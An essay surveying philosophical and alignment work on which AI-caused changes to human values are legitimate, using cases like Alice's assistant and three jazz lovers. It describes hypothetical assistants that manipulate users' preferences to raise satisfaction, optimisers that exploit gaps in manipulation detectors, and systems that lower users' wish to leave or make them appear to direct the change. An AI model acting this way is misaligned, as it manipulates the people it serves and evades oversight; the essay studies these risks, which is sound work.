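# Legitimate and illegitimate value change: specifying which human preferences AI systems should not shift

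## What the problem is and what a solution would have to do

People's values change over their lives, often under the influence of parents, teachers, therapists, advertisers or cults. Recommender systems, chatbots and personal assistants now influence values too, because a system that responds to what people want also changes what they want. The problem of legitimate value change is to specify which of these changes an AI system may cause, precisely enough that designers can build to the specification and regulators can check compliance.

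*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a case. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and order fast food. It is already unclear which request should count. Now suppose that the assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continual encouragement to eat well. The assistant routinely soothes her and helps her eat badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what happened, although it would have horrified her when she made the first request.

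### Values, preferences and beliefs

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, such as health, honesty or music. A preference is a ranking of options, such as salad over burgers, or a long life with few burgers over a shorter one with many. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses "preference" more broadly, to mean any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking, including habits and emotional reactions.

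A person's choices can change without their values changing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into layers: passing wants, goals that are means to something else, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Alice could type the same request for fast food whether she has a craving that will be gone in an hour or has decided, after careful thought, that she would rather enjoy her meals than worry about them.

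Value change also differs from learning new facts. If Alice reads that a fish she avoided is good for her and starts ordering it, her choices change but she cares about her health as much as before. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, which would give them a false belief but leave their values unchanged. Or it could change their values without changing their factual beliefs, by pressing them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs override environmental protection.

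This distinction matters because much of the evidence concerns beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short dialogues with an AI reduced deeply held conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, for at least two months. That effect is large and lasting, but we can't infer from it how easily a chatbot can change what people care about. The two kinds of change are also hard to tell apart in practice. The assistant might soothe Alice by telling her that her blood tests look fine or by persuading her that a long life is overrated, and a record of her satisfaction would look the same either way.

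People also have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. Someone who notices a racist instinct in himself, for example, may want to be rid of it. The term includes preferences about how one's preferences may change, which Franklin and colleagues call "preference-change preferences". A person can be content to lose a taste for cigarettes but object to losing it through subliminal messages.

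That objection concerns the process, and so does legitimacy in the sense used here. A value change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the merit of the resulting values. A love of jazz is harmless, but it still matters whether someone acquired it by listening or through indoctrination by a cult. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, though its exact definition is disputed.

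### How an optimiser arrives at Alice's values

Machine-learning researchers describe a system like Alice's assistant in five terms. The state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: the hour, the contents of the fridge, how worried Alice is. An action is one thing the system can do, such as suggesting a recipe or offering reassurance. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The reward function gives each step a score, and the horizon is the number of steps over which the scores add up. An optimiser searches for the policy with the highest expected total,

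$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $H$ is the horizon and $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and arriving in state $s_{t+1}$.

Alice's frame of mind is part of the state, so the assistant's actions can change it. Suppose the reward is her satisfaction each week and the assistant has only two policies. Encouragement earns 5 every week. Soothing earns 2 in each of the first two weeks, while Alice still resists, and 8 a week after that. Over two weeks, encouragement earns more, 10 to 4. Over four weeks the policies tie at 20, and over ten weeks soothing earns more, 68 to 50. The objective has no term for Alice's values, but over any horizon longer than four weeks it creates an influence incentive, meaning that every optimal policy alters her preferences.

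"Maximise Alice's future satisfaction" is a specification, meaning a statement of what the system should do that is precise enough to train or test it by. It is also a misspecification, because it rewards something its designers did not intend. The usual mathematical models obscure this problem because they assume a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues built a model without this assumption and found that even knowing everything about how a person will change does not settle whose evaluation should count.

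### Why the simple rules fail

A rule forbidding AI systems to change anyone's preferences would be too broad, because it would rule out influence that people want. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason for building an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Human institutions also shape preferences deliberately. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea of moral education back to Aristotle, who held that it should shape desire through habit. They also cite public health, where practitioners treat the wish to smoke as a fair target because addiction and misinformation helped to produce it. One can dispute how far that reasoning extends, since somebody has to decide which preferences count as distorted.

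Any system in regular contact with people would probably also be unable to comply. Kanwal and Tran collect decades of findings that preferences shift during ordinary interaction. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more. They favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate and turn against it when they hear the matching mortality rate. Asking people what they want can also change their answer.

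And a system that holds on to a person's existing values exerts an influence of its own. The name for the result is lock-in: holding a person or a society to present values and so blocking changes that would have been legitimate. Tomašev and colleagues model how assistants could produce it. Leaving out their terms for social influence and random exploration, the model comes down to two update rules:

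$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha (M_t - V_t) + w (E_t - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda) M_t + \lambda V_t.$$

Here $V$ stands for the person's values, $M$ for the assistant's running estimate of them, and $E$ for the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. The assistant pulls the person towards its estimate with strength $\alpha$, experience pulls the person towards $E$ with strength $w$, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the estimate catches up. Suppose conditions drift at a steady speed $v$. In the long run the estimate trails the person by $v/\lambda$, and the person trails the conditions by

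$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the person lags three times as far behind as they would with no assistant. If the estimate never updates, the gap grows as long as conditions keep changing. The person may not notice, because in the model people use an assistant more the better it matches them, and the two can match well while both fall behind.

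Tomašev and colleagues assume the pull towards the estimate, so their model describes how lock-in would work but is not evidence that today's assistants cause it. It also doesn't show that keeping up is good, and they acknowledge that resisting a society's direction can be a moral necessity.

The opposite fix is to permit any change that the person ends up happy with. Alice's assistant passes this test, but so does a competent brainwasher, who aims to make the subject approve. The rule even favours more thorough indoctrination, because a person who is only half indoctrinated still complains. Carroll and colleagues call an objective of this kind a "carte blanche" for influence.

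Data from real use suggest that approval is a poor guide even in mild cases. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare; the most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than usual. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Because a thumbs-up records approval only at the time, these figures do not show that people end up content with having changed, but they do show that such ratings would provide little warning of distortion if used to train a system.

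A solution therefore has to meet two requirements from the workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*: AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change.

### The vantage-point problem

Both simple rules fail because a value change alters the standard by which the person would judge it. In most decisions that standard stays fixed. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. The choice depends on how likely rain is and how much one minds getting wet, and the walk will not change how much one minds. Becoming a parent can change the standard. Someone indifferent to raising a child may become devoted to the child once it arrives, and may know beforehand that this is likely. Having the child would then be the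 wrong choice by their present values but the right one by their future values.

Every standard for judging a value change has problems. Judging by the person's earlier values would rule out many changes that people are later glad of, such as becoming a parent, while judging by their later values would endorse whatever change took hold. Law and policy have a criterion of the second kind, which is whether people are better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find that this criterion gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way.

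Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves and deciding on behalf of them all. He concedes that this does not settle how much weight each self should get. That gap may be tolerable when a person is choosing alone, but it is more worrying when an AI system is influencing the person, because the system's actions help determine which future selves there will be to consider.

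Another approach is to ask what the person would want under ideal conditions, with full information, time to reflect and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues object that those conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences show in the emotional parts of their lives, and for them calm reflection is the wrong test, so someone still has to choose which conditions count as ideal.

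### Why a nearly correct rule is not good enough

Suppose someone found a rule that sorts almost every case correctly. It might be good enough for a human official who reviews cases as they come in, but not for an optimiser. A small made-up example shows why.

Suppose a system can choose among 1,000 strategies, of which 100 work by illegitimate influence. A detector catches 95 of the 100 and raises no false alarms, so 905 strategies pass, 5 of them illegitimate. A strategy picked at random from the 905 would be illegitimate only about 0.55% of the time. But an optimiser picks the strategy that scores highest. If the 5 illegitimate strategies score 12 points each and the best legitimate one scores 10, the optimiser picks an illegitimate one every time.

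Improving the detector until it catches 99 of the 100 changes doesn't help if the one it misses still earns 12 points. The detector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an illegitimate strategy will still rank first. The example depends on its numbers, since survivors that earned only 8 points would have done no harm. But there is reason to expect illegitimate strategies to score higher, because a legitimate strategy can score well only by serving the person as they are or as they come to be by acceptable means, whereas an illegitimate one can also change the person to raise the score. And if the detector is used in training, the search will tend to find the strategies it misses.

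Making the detector stricter can also block legitimate strategies. If it can catch the last five only by blocking 300 legitimate ones, those will include some of the teaching and therapy that were counterexamples to the first simple rule.

### Four questions for any proposal

Proposals for telling legitimate from illegitimate value change come from philosophy, machine learning, law and mechanism design (the branch of economics that designs rules for people who pursue their own interests). The proposals look very different, but the same four questions apply to each.

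1. Does it sort the clear cases correctly? It should accept the person who learns to love jazz by listening and the patient who gains from therapy, and it should reject the cult. Borderline cases cannot settle much, since people disagree about them, but a rule that gets the clear ones wrong is not describing legitimacy.

2. Can a system or a regulator apply it using what they can observe? They see clicks, words and ratings, and values have to be inferred from these. Sharma and colleagues measured mostly the potential for distortion because users' values rarely show in a transcript. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that when someone's moral judgements shift between sessions, a designer has to know the mechanism before deciding whether to follow the shift. A rule that asks what the system caused needs a baseline too, meaning the course the person's preferences would have taken without it,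 and nobody observes that directly.

3. Does it still sort correctly when a system optimises against it? The 5 strategies out of 905 are the reason for asking this separately from the first question. A rule can agree with human judgement on every case that its authors thought of and fail on the one that an optimiser finds.

4. Does it leave room for growth? A system that does nothing cannot manipulate anybody, and so it passes the third question easily. It also teaches nobody anything. A rule has to let people become different from what they are, including in ways that they could not have described beforehand.

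## Judging a change by how it came about

One response to the vantage-point problem is to judge a value change only by the process that produced it, leaving aside the person's old and new values. As a first step towards this approach, the alignment researcher Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that people cannot avoid changing their values, because everyone eventually meets situations they had never considered, and forming an attitude to something really new changes what they value. In the next essay in her series, she asks which of these changes are legitimate.

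### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann compares three people. Daniel falls asleep from boredom at a jazz concert but suspects that the friend who took him hears something worthwhile that he is missing. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles to pay attention at first but eventually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make her love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books on jazz.

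All three end up loving jazz, so only how they came to love it can distinguish them. Ammann takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of political institutions. For example, an elected parliament can pass a bad law legitimately.

Ammann proposes that a legitimate process has two marks: the person who changes is directing the change, to some extent, and can slow, halt or redirect it if they choose. Daniel decided to listen and could have given up in any week. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then exploited her psychology until she was no longer directing the change. Ammann classes Finley's change as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley did not set out to appreciate jazz, the recommender serves its owner's commercial interests more than Finley's growth, and such platforms can encourage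 compulsive use, but none of this comes close to what the cult did to Elsa.

The criterion therefore gets the clear cases right, but she presents it only as a starting point, which she wanted to test against parenting and education. She says that self-determination leaves a good deal unexplained and that legitimacy may come in degrees. She also accepts that the criterion would forbid some good outcomes. For example, pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful would be illegitimate, because the people it changed would have had no part in the process.

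### Working towards a value one does not yet hold

Daniel's self-determination is puzzling, and Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, explains why with a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Daniel's love of jazz follows from values he already had, for instance because he wanted to share his friend's hobby, then he has only worked out the consequences of being the person he already was. If it does not follow from them, then it came to him by accident or from outside, and he did not bring it about. Either way, he has not given himself a new value.

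Callard answers that people can partly grasp a value. She uses "aspiration" for the work of acquiring a value one only partly grasps, and she calls the aspirant's reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate something the person cannot yet fully see. A would-be music lover might go to the opera partly because she has promised herself a chocolate bar at the end. She understands that reason now, but the full reason, the worth of the music, will make sense only to the person she hopes to become. If she pinches herself to stay awake, she does not yet love the music, and the pinching makes sense only as a step towards listening without needing to pinch herself.

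The standard for judging her efforts therefore comes from her later self. Her present desires cause her to keep going to the opera, and her later appreciation makes those visits a good idea, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. Strawson's dilemma depends on the assumption that if the two selves are linked, the earlier self's values must determine what the later self ought to value.

Aspiration also takes time. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason notes that people who become parents have usually spent a while, on and off, imagining parenthood and watching children, so the decision to go ahead is one step in a longer process. That fits Ammann's second mark, since a gradual process offers many chances to turn back.

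Callard's account is more favorable to Finley than Ammann's. Callard allows that an accident can start the process. For example, someone who happens to be in Osaka, where the food is exceptional, may first become interested in food there. Turning that interest into a passion takes work, and the work can be his own. By that reasoning, the recommender's videos need not count against Finley if the concerts and books were Finley's own effort to understand the music, but they would if the videos continued to drive the change.

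But much of what Callard says about aspirants also describes an eager recruit to a cult. Aspirants cannot judge their own progress, so they rely on other people's verdicts. They pretend, even to themselves, to enjoy things they do not yet enjoy. Elsa might have done all of this in her first month. Callard does say that aspirants lean less and less on their helpers, like a child learning to ride a bicycle, and this could separate the two cases. Daniel would go on listening even if his friend moved abroad. A group that has to keep up the pressure is not helping someone aspire. But a sufficiently thorough brainwashing needs no upkeep either, so fading support suggests aspiration without proving it.

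In the following chapter of the book, Callard also limits aspiration to good values, so that nobody can aspire to be a gangster. Ammann cannot use this restriction, because a purely procedural test cannot depend on whether the values are good. If a man follows an inkling and works his way at his own pace into loving the life of a gangster, his change is legitimate by Ammann's two marks.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review, calls Callard's theory "more baffling than enlightening" and objects that her aspirants feel only intellectual respect for their pursuits and have no desire to engage in them. Perhaps Daniel went back to the concerts because he was curious and enjoyed some of the tunes. Ammann's criterion would still hold in that case, because it requires Daniel to direct the process but does not require his reasons to be proleptic.

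### Why endorsement is not enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a simpler account of self-determination, based on meta-preferences. In his view, people act of their own free will when they want to be moved by the desire that moves them. Rostbøll explains Frankfurt's example of an addict who hates his addiction. This addict wants the drug but does not want to want it. Frankfurt contrasted him with a willing addict, who is content to be moved by his desire for the drug. For value change, this account would suggest asking whether the person endorses the new value.

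Callard objects that endorsement cannot create a value. People decide what to endorse using the values they already have, and concluding that one ought to value something is different from valuing it. Daniel could have decided on the first evening that he ought to love jazz and still not have loved it.

The problem is worse if the cult makes Elsa want to love jazz as well as love it. Her desires would then fit together as well as Daniel's, and an account based only on that fit would not distinguish the two cases. Her planted desire to love jazz would also protect her planted love of it. According to the summary in *Frankfurt's Theory*, a willing addict who found himself wanting to abstain would do whatever was necessary to regain his desire for the drug. Likewise, if Elsa's love of jazz began to fade, she would voluntarily ask the cult for more treatment.

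Alfred Mele illustrates this problem in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with Ann and Beth, two philosophers in the same department. Ann works extraordinarily hard because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above nearly everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth a copy of Ann's values. Beth wakes up devoted to her work and, on reflection, wholeheartedly approves of her new priorities. If we consider only the two women's present minds, we must judge them the same. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth is not, so autonomy must depend partly on how a person came to hold her values.

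Frankfurt rejected that conclusion. He held that how people came by their desires makes no difference to whether they are responsible for acting on them, and some philosophers still defend that position. They could be right about responsibility, but legitimacy is a separate question about what the dean did to Beth. Even if she deserves the credit for writing a superb article, that does not settle whether he was entitled to make her the kind of person who would write it.

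Mele's own diagnosis is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to weigh up a new priority and reject it, and left her practically unable to shed the values they gave her. He makes an exception for people who arrange the bypass themselves. The diagnosis resembles Ammann's two marks, but Mele and Ammann differ on when the person must be able to correct course. Ammann asks whether they could have stopped the process while it was going on, and Mele asks whether they can get rid of the value now.

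John Christman included history in a different way. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he held that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he changed the test to whether the person would feel alienated from a trait when reflecting on how they came to have it. Daniel can learn everything about how he came to love jazz and be untroubled, while Beth would probably be appalled to hear about the dean.

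But if the brainwashers had also made Beth grateful for being brainwashed, she would learn the whole story and not object. Christman anticipated this and required that the reflection itself be free of distorting influences. That gives the right answer about Beth, but only because we already know that brainwashing distorts reflection. A good philosophy seminar also changes how people reflect, and its students tend to approve of it. For influences subtler than brainwashing, someone would first have to decide which effects on a person's reasoning count as distortion, and that is close to the original question of which value changes are legitimate.

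### Values that nobody planted

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines preference changes that nobody is to blame for. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which a person stops wanting something because they cannot have it, without being aware of the process. He contrasted it with deliberate character planning, in which someone sets out to want what is within reach, as the Stoics recommended. People who do this tend to value the available options more, rather than valuing the unavailable ones less as the fox does.

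Elster's distinction fits Ammann's criterion well, because the planner directs the change and the fox does not. It also matters politically. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argued that people who have adapted to severe deprivation may say they are satisfied with it, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that they are being treated justly.

Later writers have disputed whether adaptation is always a defect. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that people can have good reason to act on adaptive preferences that they would endorse on reflection. Elizabeth Barnes's *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) warns that the label makes it too easy to dismiss disabled people who say they are content with their bodies. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) proposes reserving the term for preferences that conflict with a person's basic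 flourishing, arose under bad conditions and would probably change under better ones.

Khader's definition deals well with deprivation, but it does not provide a procedural test, because applying it requires a view of what flourishing is. Barnes's warning suggests a reason to also be careful about calling too many changes illegitimate. Someone who loses their hearing may gradually come to care less about music and more about other things. They did not direct that change and could not have prevented the hearing loss, yet few people would call the result illegitimate. Most of us also absorb values from the groups we join without deciding to. If self-determination were strictly necessary for legitimacy, many ordinary value changes would be illegitimate.

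On a more moderate reading, a lack of self-determination matters only when another agent determines the change. Adapting to deafness would then be acceptable, but what Elsa's cult did would not. This reading would also apply to an agent that shrinks a person's apparent options without acting directly on their mind. An assistant that never mentions certain careers, or a recommender that stops showing a certain kind of music, can produce sour grapes this way, even though nobody has pressured the user, who could leave at any time.

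### Changes that nobody could have steered or stopped

A small child has no earlier self that could direct its moral education. Callard accepts that other people manage this stage, and she bases her argument on the passions people develop after they leave home. Ammann argues that parents do more than draw out adult values already latent in the child. A child who finds all violence atrocious might grow up to be a pacifist, or might conclude that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. The early leaning is compatible with both, so the child's later experiences, including its upbringing, help to decide between them.

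The two marks would make all early upbringing illegitimate, which cannot be right. A common reply looks at what the upbringing leaves the child able to do later. Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that children have rights that adults must hold in trust until the children are old enough to exercise them. Parents preserve a child's ability to choose when they teach it the violin and also teach it to question and argue, but not when they teach it that doubt is a sin.

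This amounts to an amendment that the process should help produce someone who can direct the change where no such person yet exists. It leaves a lot of room for disagreement, since every hour spent on the violin closes off something else. It is also of limited use to an AI system that deals with adults, who can already direct the change.

Precommitment raises the opposite difficulty, because a competent person chooses to prevent herself from reversing a decision. Alice did this when she told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Callard discusses the similar case of a smoker who resolves to quit. His resolution has authority over his later craving because he could judge better when he made it, and he made it partly because he expected the craving to sway him. An earlier self has no such advantage in deciding which new values to acquire, since its only claim to authority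 is that it came first. So the assistant should hold Alice to her instruction when she has a craving, but not after a considered change of mind about what matters in her life, if it can tell the two apart.

A reader who commented on Ammann's essay raised a harder case: some value changes could be like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. The person would endorse the change both now and with fuller knowledge, but no one could safely halt it once it was underway. The reader thought such a change would be illegitimate but acceptable. Ammann saw the appeal but doubted that there is always one answer to what a person would endorse with fuller knowledge, and she did not see how anyone could apply the idea without knowing that answer. She preferred to keep the criterion and miss out on some good changes, because giving it up risked much worse outcomes.

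Mele's exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves suggests a simpler reply. Surgery under anaesthetic cannot safely stop halfway either, and we accept it because the patient could have refused beforehand. A change could count as legitimate if the person had a real chance to refuse at the last safe point and knew it was the last. This works best when people understand what they are agreeing to. The more a change would transform them, the less they can picture the result. Their consent is then less like a patient's consent to an appendix removal.

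### What an optimiser can do with an open exit

People who direct a process of change can usually also stop it, but not always. Greenspan describes Frankfurt's counterexamples to the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. In these cases, someone acts for their own reasons, unaware that other causes would have produced the same action anyway. Suppose that Daniel's friend had a hypnotist standing by in case Daniel lost interest in jazz, and that Daniel never did. He could not have stopped, yet his love of jazz seems to be as much his own as it would be without the hypnotist. The friend behaved badly in being prepared to have Daniel hypnotized.

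The reverse case, in which the person can leave but no longer directs the change, matters more for AI systems. None of these philosophers was writing about an optimiser trained to satisfy their conditions, so what follows is an inference from their accounts.

Suppose that a series of jazz recommendations runs for up to 20 weeks. The listener can leave at the start of any week with one click, and the system earns a point for every week they stay. If $q$ is the chance that the listener wants to leave in a given week, and anyone who wants to leave does so, the system's expected score is

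$$\sum_{t=1}^{20} (1-q)^t.$$

With $q$ at 10%, the system's expected score is about 7.9 points. If it can find a way of talking to the listener that lowers $q$ to 1%, its expected score rises to about 18.0. A rule that the exit must stay open doesn't change this comparison. The person could have stopped in both cases, and the rule restricts what the system may do to the button but not what it may do to $q$.

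Another reader, commenting on Ammann's essay, describes a stark version of the same pattern. You get a million dollars for each pill you take, but each pill makes you slightly more like a murderer. You can decline any pill, but each one you take makes you a little more willing to take the next.

Forbidding the system to lower $q$ would be a mistake, because Daniel's wish to give up also faded as the music began to make sense to him, and a good teacher has the same effect on pupils. We want $q$ to fall only through acceptable influence, but the criterion was supposed to define "acceptable influence".

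Self-determination is no safer if designers measure it by who takes the initiative. A system rewarded when the user starts each step may learn to prompt the user to ask. Alice's assistant could teach her over several weeks that reassurance was what it did best, then wait for her to request it, and she would appear in the transcript to be directing everything.

It might help to withdraw the system for a month and see whether the user's wish to leave comes back. This would expose any influence that needs constant renewal. But if designers trained the system to pass this test, training would favour influence that lasts, including the kind that leads people to seek out more of it, as the willing addict seeks out the drug.

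The two marks still have some use despite these difficulties. A regulator can check that a cancel button exists and works, and that the company does not punish people for using it. A system that fails these checks has plainly taken away the ability to stop. Passing them shows much less, because nobody can tell from a log why a user stayed.

### Why blocking a legitimate change is also a harm

A system that left people's values exactly as it found them would avoid all these problems, but it could also block legitimate changes. Later in her series, Ammann argues that blocking them is also a harm. This claim needs a defence, because someone can accept that a change would be legitimate without thinking it wrong to prevent it.

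She asks the reader to imagine a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops people from taking up pursuits that might change what they care about. Most people would call it authoritarian. It would violate freedom as the philosopher Philip Pettit defines it, as freedom from arbitrary power, and as Charles Taylor does, as determining the shape of one's own life.

Drawing on Kant, Rawls and Mill, Ammann adds that people would agree on reflection to protect this freedom. By Kant's test, anyone who wants to remain free to change their own values should want everyone else to have the same freedom. People designing a society without knowing their own place in it, as Rawls proposed, would also protect that freedom. Mill argues that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should keep open the possibility of changing their minds. His argument bears most directly on AI systems,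 because it gives even people who are happy with their present values a reason not to have a machine preserve those values.

The argument applies only to systematic or arbitrary obstruction, and a friend who declines to take you to a jazz concert has not obstructed you in either way. An assistant that advises millions of people in every part of their lives differs from the friend because its omissions are systematic, even if nobody intends them.

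Another reader of the series objected to its premise, arguing that we don't want our ultimate values to change, and that what looks like value change is only a revision of our views about how to serve them. If so, preserving someone's ultimate values could not harm them. Ammann replies that one can always invent a deeper fixed value to explain away a change. If someone comes to love poetry, one can say they were after pleasure all along, and one can say the same if they give it up. Because this explanation fits every possible outcome, it gives no reason to believe that the fixed value exists.

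Obstruction can also happen without prohibition. Ammann takes the idea of value collapse from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. In value collapse, an explicit measure of a value gradually replaces the value itself. What people care about guides what they notice. Once a school expresses its aims as grade averages, teachers and students attend to whatever raises the average and pay less attention to curiosity or wisdom, which the average captures badly. They then have fewer occasions to notice that something is missing. Ammann grants that measures are useful, since grades let people compare performance in mathematics with performance in history, but she worries that they weaken people's ability to discover mistakes in their values.

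AI systems could strengthen this effect. A human recruiter reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. An AI system that scores applications against the firm's existing criteria will be better at finding people who match them, but it will also more reliably pass over those who might have prompted the firm to revise them. Ammann gives the example of George, who asks his AI assistant what hobby to take up. If it chooses by the values he already has, or tries to make him more predictable, he becomes less likely to discover something he could not have known he would love. Her cases show how this could happen, but they do not measure how often it does.

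The same concern applies to any score based on her criterion. Designers who count the exits a system offers and the steps its users initiate will improve those numbers, but may stop looking for forms of pressure or growth that the numbers don't measure.

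## Judging a change by whether the person approves of it

Another way to judge a value change is to ask whether the person approves of it. Lawyers and economists already have a working version of this test, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people towards one option but leaves the others open, such as listing the salads first on a menu. Thaler and Sunstein held that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", so that officials help people reach their goals instead of imposing their own.

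The economist Robert Sugden objected that this standard often has no definite meaning. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), he argued that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of it. The first relies on the judgment of people who admit to weak self-control, such as smokers who want to quit. This reading is clear, but Sugden thought it covered few cases. The second relies on the person's "latent" preferences, meaning what they would choose with full information and no errors of reasoning. But even people who make no errors may pick different meals when a cafeteria rearranges its counter, so removing the errors need not reveal one underlying preference.

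Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that most cases are easier than this. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, so his doctor sends him reminders. Luke wanted to take it before he got the reminders, and he is glad of them afterwards. Sunstein also thought that Sugden had underestimated how many people admit to weak self-control. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some self-control issue. Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, pointed out that the survey question was itself a nudge, because it began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue. He suggested counting the people who use tools to restrain themselves. At one betting firm with 2.7 million online users, customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week with a "panic button". Neither figure settles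 the matter, because the survey asked about any issue, however small, and the gamblers who most need the button may be the least likely to press it.

Sunstein conceded that some cases have no unique answer. In one example, Thomas is unsure whether to have a risky operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, refuses it if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it, and is content either way. Sunstein argued that the standard still rules out any nudge that leaves people unhappy with the result. He would choose among the remaining nudges by looking directly at people's welfare or at what informed people choose when they have to decide actively.

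Sugden doubted that the standard achieves even that much. Thomas might agree to the operation and then, on his way to the operating theatre, read a website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused. His approval depends on how somebody has just described the options, so the doctor cannot use it to decide how to describe them. This difficulty can arise even if Thomas's values have not changed.

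### When the intervention changes the judge

The difficulty is worse when an intervention does change someone's values. Paul and Sunstein raised it for life-changing decisions, and Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, works through an example. A man without children slightly prefers to remain that way, but he expects that adopting a child would reverse his preference. Pettigrew gives his values illustrative numbers:

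| Who is judging | Value of staying child-free | Value of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| The man before he chooses | 12 | 8 |
| The man later, if he stayed child-free | 12 | 8 |
| The man later, if he adopted | 4 | 128 |

The man will be glad afterwards whether the government nudges him into adopting or leaves him alone, so the government cannot use his approval to decide which to do. Paul and Sunstein suggest that a direct measure of welfare might settle the choice, but they acknowledge serious questions about whether the goods in two such different lives can be compared.

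### The earlier self

An obvious remedy is to ask for the man's approval before nudging him. He would refuse, and the government would have to leave him alone. This protects people against anyone who plans to change their values and rely on their approval afterward. It would also have protected Elsa, who, when she first met the cult, presumably didn't want a drug to make her love jazz.

But the earlier self is often badly placed to judge. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise and also changes their core preferences and goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. People learn what being in love is like, and their core preferences and goals may change too. Before the experience, they lack both the knowledge and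 the values with which they will later assess it. If they can approve only of what they already understand and care about, they will have to turn down much of what would help them grow.

People can approve of some growth in advance. *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew's book on these decisions, describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He expects spending time with a more playful friend to change him, and he welcomes that. Daniel wanted to find out what his friend heard in jazz. Paul herself suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. This lets the earlier self approve of more changes, but it doesn't help separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, because joining a cult is also a way to discover who one will become.

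The earlier self may also have been indoctrinated already. After a year in the cult, Elsa is the earlier self for any therapy that might undo the cult's influence. If the test is whether she approves in advance, she can veto the therapy, and the cult's influence becomes permanent.

### The later self

If we ask the later self, both Elsa's therapy and the cult's treatment pass the test, provided they work. Paul's best-known example shows why the approval of people who have changed is such weak evidence. Suppose you have the chance to become a vampire, and all your friends who have done so tell you that it is wonderful and that you cannot understand until you try it. They may be right, but becoming a vampire may also make people like being vampires, whatever they were like before, and your friends would say the same thing in either case.

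The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined the everyday version of this reasoning, "I'll be glad I did it". It can be a good reason to go for a run, but Pettigrew adapts one of Harman's examples to show where it fails. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she conceives now, she will be glad she did, because she will love that particular child and will not wish for a different one, but her future gladness is a poor reason not to wait.

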